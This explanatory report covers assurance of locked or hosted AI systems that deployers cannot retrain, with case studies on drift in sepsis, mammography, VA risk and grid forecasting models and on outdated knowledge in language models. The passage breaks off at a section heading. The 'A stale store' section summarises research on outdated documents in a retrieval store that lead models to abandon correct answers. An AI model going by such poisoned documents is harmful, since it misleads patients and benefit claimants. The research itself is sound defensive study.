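# Assuring AI systems that only their outside developers can update, in healthcare, infrastructure and public services

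## What a fixed AI system is and who can change it

A fixed AI system is one whose learned parameters, the numbers produced by training, do not change while people use it. Hospitals, utilities and public agencies use such systems to warn of sepsis, read mammograms, forecast demand for water or power, and answer staff questions. Often an outside company built the model and only that company can retrain or replace it, but the organisation that runs the system is still responsible for the results. Assurance means showing, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and showing it again as equipment, populations and rules change, even though the model does not.

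In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported too many of them, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, supplies the model to warn staff of patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and other hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

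Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model was giving wrong results for patients with a new disease or correctly detecting that wards held sicker people after hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. The university could stop the alerts without knowing which explanation was right, but Epic would have had to do any retraining.

### Three arrangements

The developer is the outside organisation that built the model or product and is the only one that can retrain or replace it. The deployer is the hospital, utility or agency that runs it. Many newer products have a second developer because they are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt to particular uses. Engineers call a fixed model "frozen" and regulators call it "locked". The glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical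 devices, defines a locked model as one that always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. A language model often meets only the second condition, because many products choose each word partly at random.

AI medical devices have mostly reached hospitals as locked products. A 2019 FDA discussion paper noted that the AI software the agency had cleared typically contained only algorithms that manufacturers had locked before marketing, and that later changes to the algorithm would likely need a new review. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, still described marketed AI devices as locked when it covered the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which lets manufacturers make certain pre-agreed changes after authorisation. Locked products still get new versions, but the algorithm stays fixed between them. *From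 model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software-version updates.

A deployer can also run a copy of the model on its own machines and receive no updates. A water company might do this because it keeps its operational technology, the computers and controllers that run pumps and valves, off the internet. No outsider can alter such a copy, even to repair it. The deployer may have the model's parameters but lack the training data, the skills or the legal right to retrain it.

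A hosted model runs on the machines of the developer or a cloud company, and the deployer sends it inputs over a network. The deployer cannot alter the model, which the developer can change overnight. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes agents (language models that staff have connected to tools and documents) whose performance declines even though no user has changed them. It attributes this to updated model weights, stale document indexes, changed software interfaces and expired permissions. When someone in the legal department of a large aerospace company asked how anyone would notice if such an agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, no one could answer. This single anecdote doesn't show how common the problem is, but these are the right questions to ask about any hosted system.

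The main danger with both locked products and isolated copies is that they become outdated, because the model stays the same while the world changes. A hosted model can also become outdated if its developer leaves it alone for long enough. It has the added danger that the developer may change it without notice, in which case the deployer's own test results apply to a model that is no longer running.

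Some systems combine these arrangements. A hospital may contract with one company for a product that calls a foundation model that another company hosts. The product's developer is then also a deployer, with no more power over the underlying model than the hospital has.

### Why developers lock models and keep the key

The best reason for locking an AI system is that a test measures only one version, and its result may not hold for the next. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two county emergency departments, covered only version 1.0 and warns that later changes to weights or thresholds may alter how the alert performs. If a model changed every week, the version under study would be replaced before the study could finish. Locking makes the evidence easier to interpret, but this does not settle whether a locked system is safer than one that changes.

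The reasons for giving the developer, rather than the hospital, the power to unlock the model are less purely about safety. One is regulatory responsibility, because the manufacturer obtained the authorisation and a hospital that retrained the model would be running something no regulator had reviewed. Another is property, since the parameters and training data are much of what the company sells. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) reports that most creators of foundation models take a "trust us" approach and let customers trace little or nothing of what went into them.

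A separate model for each hospital would also need separate testing, which takes many cases. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system in the UK's National Health Service. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, they estimate that checking whether the system is equivalent to human readers in a single subgroup of women takes roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Few developers would want to repeat that for every customer, and few customers could supply enough cases.

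### The layers of a deployed system

The model is only one part of what a deployer runs, and control over the other parts is more evenly spread.

| Layer | What it contains | Who can usually alter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors and data feeds | Scanners, meters, laboratory results, record fields | The deployer and its equipment suppliers |
| Model | The learned parameters | The developer alone |
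| Threshold | The score above which the system raises an alert or acts | The deployer or the developer, depending on the product |
| Prompt and documents | Standing instructions to a language model, and the files it reads at the moment of use | The company that configures the product; the deployer for its own files |
| Workflow | Who sees the output, when, and what they do next | The deployer, within what the software allows |

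People change the data feed without thinking of this as changing the AI system. In the retrospective part of the Google study, the model would have recalled 10.9% of women for further tests when the images came from a newer mammography machine, compared with 6.3% for an older machine from the same manufacturer. Replacing a hospital's scanners may change its AI system more than a software update would.

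The threshold is the layer where a deployer has most to gain from knowing who is in control. Kelly and colleagues set theirs using images from 2016, then ran the system at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24 without letting its output affect any decision. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team made the threshold stricter, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10% without any change to the model's weights. They expect such adjustments to handle moderate drift but think large changes in imaging may require retraining. The team included researchers from Google, the system's developer, whereas an ordinary hospital would have had to ask the developer for the adjustment.

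How much a hospital can change on its own varies by product. Transpara, a mammography program that appears in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, lets the user choose the score above which it marks a suspicious region. When the operator chooses the threshold that sorts mammograms for reading, that choice also determines how much reading work the program saves. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, therefore calls the saving "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology".

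The way a hospital handles a model's alerts can make the model perform worse, even if nobody changes the model itself. Many hospitals mute repeated sepsis alerts for a while to spare their staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this muting for the second version of the Epic model and found that the area under the curve fell to 0.53. The area under the curve is the chance that the system ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who does not (a coin toss scores 0.5). The score probably fell because patients who are developing sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute then silences the alert that would have come in time. The study covered one regional health system and the general version of the model, which, according to the paper, would probably do better after recalibration (a correction of the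 output scores) to local data.

### Mapping the supply chain

Before a deployer can say who controls each layer, it has to identify the parties involved. Sheh and Geappen divide an AI supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and ask who creates or develops, hosts, assembles and uses each one. Their worked example is a hospital negotiating for a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital deals with the integrator, the firm that sets up the product and may write the system prompt (the standing instructions). Behind the integrator are the software's developers, the companies that host it, and the creators of one or more models. The hospital should at least learn which model and version it is getting, so that it can watch for reports of problems with that model elsewhere. If the chatbot reads admissions and patient records, the hospital is also a data supplier, and its records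 may have to be cleaner than a human reader would need.

The map can reveal things that no one thought to mention. Sheh and Geappen imagine a chatbot that normally uses a specialised medical model but switches to a general one, without telling users, when the medical model is unavailable. A hospital that knows about the second model can insist that the chatbot tell users when it switches. Levy and Berger would add permissions, schedules, connected tools and a named owner to the inventory. Neither scheme has been tested much. Sheh and Geappen leave evaluation to future work, and Levy and Berger tried theirs on six scenarios that they wrote themselves. Both schemes still take little effort to use as lists of questions for a supplier.

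### Drift, decay and the measures of error

Input drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, such as the change caused by the newer mammography machines. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also drift, even if the inputs look the same. For example, a sepsis model might have learned that fever with fast breathing usually meant a bacterial infection. In the spring of 2020, the same signs often meant COVID-19, so the same score would have corresponded to a different risk.

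Knowledge decay is the growing gap between what a fixed model learned and the facts, guidelines or rules now in force. It matters most for language models. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of endometrial and cervical cancer, where molecular classifications are still evolving and AI models have to be kept current with changing risk categories and treatment guidelines. A fixed model will continue to apply the categories it learned after they have changed.

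Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 of them should have it.

The other common measures are easiest to explain with a numerical example. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* considers 100 intensive-care patients, of whom 11 have sepsis. A model trained on data from 2008–2010 missed one more septic patient and raised seven more false alarms in 2017–2019 than in 2008–2010. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2008–2010 it detected 9 of the 11 septic patients and raised 30 false alarms among the other 89.

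- Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system catches, falls from 9 in 11 (82%) to 8 in 11 (73%).
- Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it leaves alone, falls from 59 in 89 (66%) to 52 in 89 (58%).
- Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, falls from 9 in 39 (23%) to 8 in 45 (18%).

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If the original model is used in a ward where one patient in 100 has sepsis, only about 2% of its alarms will be right, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A deployer can therefore see a system get much worse in daily use even though the model can still tell sick patients from well ones as accurately as before.

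### What autonomy changes

The FDA places AI products on a spectrum from assistive to autonomous. An assistive product shows a radiologist where an abnormality might be. An autonomous one might pick out the normal X-rays and write their reports without a radiologist.

A study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, summarised by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, gives some idea of what clinicians contribute when they stand between a language model and a patient. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115 of 1,469 encounters; 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes and 48 did not. If the model had written the notes itself, all 115 could have appeared. A harmful recommendation in the notes does not necessarily harm the patient, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure. Clinicians also cannot be relied on to catch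 a model's errors. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

Still, a person who checks outputs also leaves a record. The deployer can see from each override that someone disagreed, and in Michigan nurses' complaints led the university to pause the alerts. An autonomous system receives far fewer such corrections. When a program signs off X-rays as normal on its own, the hospital may not learn of a missed tumour until the patient comes back with symptoms, perhaps a year later, and the program will have been reading X-rays the same way all that time.

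## How fixed prediction systems lose accuracy

A fixed model can work well for years or get worse within weeks of a change in the world around it. Following one system for a long time gives the best evidence of which to expect. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA), which has more than five million patients in primary care, has one of the largest long-term records of this kind.

### A national risk score from 2016 to 2020

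Every week the VA runs an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs, which estimates each patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined version 2.5, which the VA put into use in January 2019 with weights derived from 2016 records. They used those weights to score the records of 7.2 million veterans for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked who had gone into hospital or died by the following March. They never updated the weights, so their results resemble what a deployer would see if it could not retrain the model.

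The VA ranks patients by score, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. At that cut-off, none of the six measures that Kolla and colleagues tracked changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By 2020, positive predictive value had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm flagged, had risen from 8.5% to 8.8%. Because the population is so large, that rise meant 18,288 more false positives, on top of roughly 450,000. Sensitivity and overall accuracy barely changed and the area under the curve was stable, so monitoring only those three measures would have missed the decline.

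The yearly rates in the study help to explain the fall.

| Scores from December of | Patients admitted or dead within 90 days | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

The VA flags a tenth of its patients every year, however many are about to fall ill. When fewer go into hospital, more of the flagged patients must be false positives. If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level, the lower rate of admissions and deaths would by itself have reduced positive predictive value to 14.4%, almost exactly the observed figure. The algorithm was still about as good at putting the right people in the top tenth, but its probabilities had become too high. The average prediction was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the share of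 patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how often veterans visited clinics and hospitals, but the dates fit only partly. The largest one-year fall in positive predictive value, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The pandemic reached most American hospitals only in the last few weeks of the 90 days after December 2019, so something else probably contributed to the fall. Kolla and colleagues say little about this fall because their two shorter comparisons, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, both leave it out. It also came in version 2.5's first year of service, whereas the scores for the steady years before it were calculated retrospectively.

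They also looked at how the VA uses the scores. Some of its offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which was 2.9% for the 2018 scores and 2.8% for the 2020 scores. But among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the proportion who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. The statistic therefore covered a healthier group than before, a change that could not be seen from the overall share. The visits may still have helped, since a seriously ill person can benefit from palliative care without a hospital admission in the next three months.

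### Fewer cases, more false alarms

A hypothetical system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, used on 1,000 people, illustrates the effect of a falling case rate.

- If 10% of them have the condition, there are 100 cases. The system catches 80 and raises false alarms for 90 of the other 900 people. Of its 170 alarms, 80 are right, so positive predictive value is 47%.
- If 4% have the condition, there are 40 cases. The system catches 32 and raises false alarms for 96 of the other 960. Of its 128 alarms, 32 are right, so positive predictive value is 25%.

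The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of people who have the condition, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In this example the staff get fewer alarms than before, and three in four are now false. The model is no worse, although the staff could reasonably conclude that the system has broken. Retraining would therefore do little to help. A stricter threshold would remove some false alarms, but the system would then miss more cases.

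The same arithmetic can mislead a buyer before the system is installed. Developers often test on sets with extra diseased cases, because an ordinary sample would contain too few cases of a rare condition. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that predictive values from such a set may not apply in routine practice. If a hospital finds far more false alarms than advertised, the cause may be its lower share of diseased cases rather than drift.

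### Sorting drift by what has changed

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) hosted an expert group on how to recognise drift in medical AI. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's view. The paper uses X for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts, and classifies drift by which probability has changed.

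- Covariate drift is another name for input drift, a change in P(X).
- Target drift is a change in the outcome, P(y). The condition becomes rarer, or staff start recording it differently.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between the two, P(y given X), for instance because doctors have adopted new diagnostic criteria.

The calculation above involves only target drift, but real cases usually involve more than one kind of drift. Rotalinti and colleagues note that COVID-19 vaccination made the disease rarer, which is target drift, and also made an infected person less likely to die, which is concept drift. At the VA, 19 inputs had shifted markedly by 2020, including telehealth use and days spent in hospital. Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the inputs they suspected, but its accuracy fell just as much. This would be expected if the fall in admissions and deaths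 caused most of the decline.

Drift varies in speed as much as in cause. The MHRA group gives the examples of gradual drift over 5 to 10 years and abrupt drift over days or weeks. Most of the well-measured cases are abrupt, perhaps because a sudden change is easier to notice and to date.

### A changed instrument

Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening AI whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machines, although the model itself had not changed. The evaluation used past images from a screening service in north-east Scotland, where engineers had upgraded four machines of the same make and model on different dates. The AI's recall rate jumped at each machine when the new software arrived, so a coincidence is very unlikely. The AI would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in a given month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% after it.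 No woman had unnecessary tests as a result, because the AI played no part in their care.

The radiologists read images much as before, so they would have had little reason to suspect the new software. The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version, which the AI's developer calculated from images the service supplied.

Such changes can also affect human readers. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven features of how a clinic takes a mammogram, including the machine version and the X-ray exposure. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, the features affected radiologists as well as AI models. When both get worse together, comparing them may not reveal the problem.

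### Changed behaviour

Electricity companies forecast demand so that power stations can match it. The usual models learn from several years of data on demand, weather and the calendar, and they assume that people will keep behaving as they did. That assumption failed in March 2020, when France went into lockdown. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the average error of a type of model widely used in France rose from its normal level of about 1% of demand to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown. Experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

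This was concept drift, a change in how demand depended on inputs such as temperature and the day of the week. With offices shut, demand on a cold Tuesday followed a pattern more like a Saturday's. Recent data alone did not solve the problem. The model that Obst and colleagues studied already took the previous day's and previous week's demand as inputs, but adjusting its parameters still improved its forecasts. The researchers all worked for Électricité de France, the country's main electricity provider, and could make that adjustment themselves. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, to anticipate what would happen in France.

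In *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021), baseline models trained on demand and weather data from before the pandemic predicted electricity demand for each day of the next ten weeks without any correction. Daily errors fluctuated widely and peaked above 10% between roughly the 40th and 60th day, so waiting a few weeks would not have resolved them. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that adding data on people's movements, which the original models had no input for, cut the error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

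The design of the model also mattered. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) trained several neural networks on data from 2009 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2020. Most had larger errors in spring and summer, but a temporal convolutional network lost much less accuracy than the others. A single shock is weak evidence for preferring that design in general.

Grids now face a slower and probably more lasting change as companies build data centres for AI. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) cites utilities' five-year peak demand forecasts rising from 38 gigawatts in 2023 to 128 gigawatts in 2024, with data centres accounting for about 90 gigawatts. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty of forecasting this demand to factors outside traditional demand models, such as competition between AI companies, supply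 bottlenecks and government policy. People revise the utilities' long-range planning forecasts as news arrives, so these forecasts don't measure how badly a fixed short-term model would do. But a model whose training data end before a large data centre connects to the local grid has no examples of that centre's demand.

### Changed policy

American courts use pretrial risk tools, statistical scores that estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again if released before trial. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson argue that a tool built on data from before bail reform will make inaccurate predictions after it. Suppose a county starts sending text-message reminders, and half as many people miss their hearings. The tool will still give the old, higher risk estimates. A judge who relies on them may then jail people who can be safely released because of the reform, and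 the reform will look less successful than it was.

Checks on the tool's inputs would probably not reveal the problem. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* notes that most items in the three most common tools are static, meaning they record facts about a defendant that cannot change, such as criminal history. A reminder scheme would not alter these items. Only comparing predicted with actual outcomes after the reform would show that the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

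Dalakian's *Open the Jail Cell Doors, HAL* defends the use of pretrial risk assessment tools, arguing for "a guarded embrace" of them. A court could accept that argument and still have a tool whose numbers are out of date. A more direct answer to Koepke and Robinson would be that a tool can overstate everyone's risk and still rank defendants correctly. If reminders reduce missed hearings by the same proportion for everyone, the ranking stays the same, and the court can correct the overstatement by attaching new rates to the old scores.

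I find it hard to see why the proportion would be the same, though.

Reminders help people who might forget a hearing but do little about people who intend to flee. Calculating new rates also requires new outcome data, which a court has only for the people it releases, since it can't learn whether those it detained would have come back.

### How common decline is

The most quoted figure on this question comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets and found that quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. The study simulated 20,000 deployments for each combination, each time training the model on the year of data before a random date and comparing its error at the start with its error some time later.

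That figure does not measure how many deployed products will fail. Of the 32 datasets, 15 covered flight delays at American airports and 11 covered share prices, so two subjects supplied more than three-quarters of them. The rest covered waiting times at four outpatient facilities and the weather in Basel. The figure also includes everything from slow decline to sudden collapse, and a product can lose some accuracy and still be worth using. Vela and colleagues left out data with abrupt changes, so their experiment does not show what happens after events like a lockdown or a scanner upgrade.

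The study also found that models' accuracy can change in very different ways on the same data. A neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model with the same training and test data stayed accurate. Some models kept a reasonable typical error while their worst errors grew. Other models' accuracy varied with the seasons, and a model trained on three months of weather data varied more than the same model trained on a full year. A deployer therefore can't tell from drift in the data alone whether its own model is losing accuracy.

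Several models in the experiment, including ones for patient traffic and weather, had almost the same error after several years. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews work on seven models of acute kidney injury that also ranked patients about equally well for nine years, although their probabilities became less reliable. Models predicting hospital deaths, tested on Maryland records, remained effective for more than a year before gradually declining. But the review also cites strong evidence that models of cardiac surgery risk got worse between 2012 and 2019.

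Language models that do a narrow prediction task can also stay accurate as the data changes. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trained models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022. The patients' ages, the length of the reports and the scanner software all changed over that time. With the better of two training methods, a model of four billion parameters had an average F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and its maximum is 1), and its results typically varied by about 6% from one 90-day period to another. A model a quarter of the size scored 0.75 and varied by 11%. However, finding neck fractures in written reports is a fairly stable task, and the result doesn't apply to questions whose right answers change, such as which treatment a guideline recommends.

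### From wrong predictions to harm

Almost all of this evidence comes from running a model on old records. Yousef and colleagues stress that such work measures performance on existing data, and that only a study in which staff use the system can show its effect on decisions and patients. The VA study counts veterans whom the algorithm wrongly flagged, but does not show that anyone received worse care. The Scottish evaluation shows how many women an AI would have recalled, which is a good reason to test a system before use but is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

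Old records also become harder to interpret once staff act on a system's warnings. If a nurse's early response to a sepsis alarm prevents sepsis, the records show a false alarm. Rotalinti and colleagues note that a sepsis model can change patients' condition, the tests doctors order and the relation between the two. A system that prevents harm may therefore appear to become less accurate. Conversely, if tired staff start to ignore the alarms, more of the predicted cases will occur, and the system's positive predictive value will rise even though it no longer helps patients.

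## How a language model's knowledge goes out of date

A language model answers from what it learned in training unless someone gives it other text. Its developer collects training text only up to a certain date, called the training cutoff. If a medical society revises a guideline after that date, the model can offer only the earlier version. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with cancer treatment, warns that such an answer may come with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard. That makes the outdated answer harder to spot than an ordinary mistake.

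### Why old answers survive

The cutoff is only part of the problem, because the training text also contains more old text than new. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) checked this in *Facts Fade Fast* for OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public. They searched that text for the titles of Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question. More recent reviews tended to have fewer mentions, because people had had less time to quote them.

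Training doesn't mark information as out of date. In 2011, a Cochrane review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections called for larger studies. The 2019 version concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk of further infections, though perhaps only slightly. A model trained on both versions has no separate record that the second replaced the first. It may learn the order from surrounding text, but not reliably.

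*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know when medical guidelines changed. For each year from 2000 to 2026, models had to say whether they agreed with an old recommendation and with a new one. A model that knew when the guideline changed would switch its answers at that year. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern over time. These figures are rough, because the percentages imply a sample of only about 55 pairs of guidelines.

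### Tests of outdated medical knowledge

Vladika and colleagues built 16,501 questions from Cochrane reviews. Each question had a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and a later review had changed the verdict for 512 of them. Eight models answered from memory, and between 32% (OLMo 2) and 41% (DeepSeek-V3) of their answers matched the outdated verdict.

Those shares are weaker evidence than they look. A model guessing at random among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 of the 512 questions, so a model that always gave this cautious reply would give the outdated verdict 46% of the time. The models' explanations are stronger evidence, because they often cited old reviews, some from a decade earlier. On the full set of questions, average scores were also lower for every year after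 2016 than for any year before it, although the models' training text ran into 2023. The training cutoff can't explain a decline that starts so early, but newer questions may be harder.

Guan, Jin and colleagues separated outdated knowledge from guesswork better. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions, each about a difference between two versions of a clinical guideline. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and either of the other wrong ones 2.9%. About five in six of its wrong recommendations were therefore outdated ones, compared with the one in three expected from guessing.

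Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. So a deployer can't assume that the model knows a rule just because it came out a few months before the cutoff.

Newer models have the same difficulty with public benefits. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests models on SNAP, the American food assistance programme, whose rules vary by state. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9%, even though it could search the web and ask follow-up questions. A June analysis of earlier models found that they did worse than average on immigrants' eligibility, which a recent federal law had changed. They did better on exceptions to the work requirements, which had changed at the same time. Vals AI suspects that people had written much more about the work requirements, which would fit the evidence from OLMo 2.

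### New York's chatbot for businesses

In October 2023 New York City launched the MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and answered business owners' questions about city rules. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) showed that some of its answers would have led them to break the law. Outdated information explains only some of these errors.

- **The minimum wage.** The bot gave it as $15 an hour after it had risen to $16 in 2024, according to *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, a Reuters report that the Lincoln Daily News carried. The bot went online before the rise, so this looks like knowledge decay.
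- **Cash.** The bot told restaurants that they could refuse it, although a 2020 law requires businesses to accept it. That law was three years old at launch, so the cutoff is an unlikely cause. Text from before 2020 may have outweighed it, or the bot may have failed to find it.
- **Tips.** The bot told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, which state labour law forbids. According to Wilkins, in *Fight City Hall*, it drew this conclusion from city information that it had quoted. The city page that it cited did not address the question, as Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) noted. This was a fault of search and reasoning, and a newer model could have made the same mistake.

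The city added disclaimers and improved some answers. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken the bot down by February 2026, after a new mayor called it "functionally unusable". A more recent training cutoff would probably have corrected the wage but not the advice on tips.

### Four hundred rules

Suppose an agency's assistant needs current information on 400 rules, and each rule has a 5% chance of changing in any year. After three years, the expected number out of date is 400 × (1 − 0.95³), or about 57. This is less than the 60 changes expected over that time (20 a year) because some rules change more than once.

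The three years start at the training cutoff, which comes months before the developer releases the model. GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023, seven months before OpenAI released the model in May 2024. For Meta's Llama 3.3 the gap was about twelve months. If an agency then spends six months validating a model like Llama 3.3 and three more putting it into service, the model's knowledge is about 21 months old before anyone relies on it.

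| Stage | Months since cutoff | Rules out of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 12 | 20 |
| Go-live | 21 | 34 |
| One year in service | 33 | 53 |
| Three years in service | 57 | 86 |

The 5% is an assumption, and the Cochrane data are only a loose check on it. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once since 2000, and the verdict changed on a third of them. At 5% a year, a third would change in about eight years, which is plausible, but Cochrane may update a review sooner when new evidence is likely to overturn it. An agency can get a better estimate by counting the amendments to its own rulebook. It should also expect amendments to come in batches, as they did when the federal law changed SNAP, and to affect rules that people often ask about, such as this year's rates.

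### Retrieval, step by step

The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* lists periodic retraining, retrieval and links to live databases as remedies for knowledge decay. Retraining requires the developer, but retrieval gives the model current documents at the time of use. Because this doesn't change the model's parameters, a deployer can set it up without the developer's help if the product accepts the deployer's own files.

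1. **Document store.** The deployer collects its guidelines, manuals and notices. Software cuts them into passages and usually converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. **Search.** The software converts the user's question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to it. The test system in *RAGStress* (2026), for example, takes the best five.
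3. **Insertion.** The software places those passages in the prompt with the question.
4. **Answer.** The model writes its reply from the prompt and from what it learned in training, ideally naming the passage it used.

The measured gains from adding search vary widely. Vladika and colleagues added the top PubMed search result to each of their 512 questions, and five models' scores rose by 3 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, though none exceeded 43. Guan, Jin and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two sets of medical search tools, which changed accuracy on current guidance by between −3.2 and +5.6 points. In the SNAP study, web search alone raised the average score from 28.2% to 32.7%, and letting the model ask follow-up questions helped far more.

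Results are much better when researchers give the model the right document directly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97–100% of trials. Each document was a single line stating the recommended approach, which is easier to follow than a 90-page guideline. Even so, the contrast suggests that much of the potential gain is lost in the document store and the search, which a deployer can improve.

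### A stale store

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine. They measured how often models that had answered a question correctly from memory got it wrong after reading one outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened to 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These comparisons used only about 50 questions per model, but the effect is large. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

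A neglected document store can therefore make a system worse than having no store. Deployers usually instruct the model to rely on the stored documents. This protects users from the model's outdated training, but it also makes an outdated document more harmful, so a deployer that gives this instruction has to be more careful about what it leaves in the store.

Adding the new document without removing the old one only partly fixes the problem. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the right documents and 64.6% when outdated ones were included. Reranking the documents or filtering them first did not help, and both methods scored 62.5%.

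### A missed document

Search can fail even when the document store is up to date. Suppose a benefits manual gives an income limit and a later notice raises it. The search finds the manual, whose wording is closer to the question, and misses the notice. The model then gives the old limit and cites an official source for it.

The standard measure of this failure is recall at k, where k is the number of passages the search returns:

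recall at k = relevant passages among the k returned ÷ all relevant passages

In the example, recall is one half. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring the search and the answer separately, because a system can find perfect evidence and fail to use it, or find nothing useful and still guess correctly. The deployer could not tell from a single accuracy figure which part to repair.

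Sometimes a search can't find the answer because the document isn't on the public web. Models in the SNAP study consistently struggled with questions that depend on local office procedure, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. State agencies hold the internal manuals and policy notices that would answer these questions, as Vals AI points out, so a general web search won't find them.

### A model that does not follow the text

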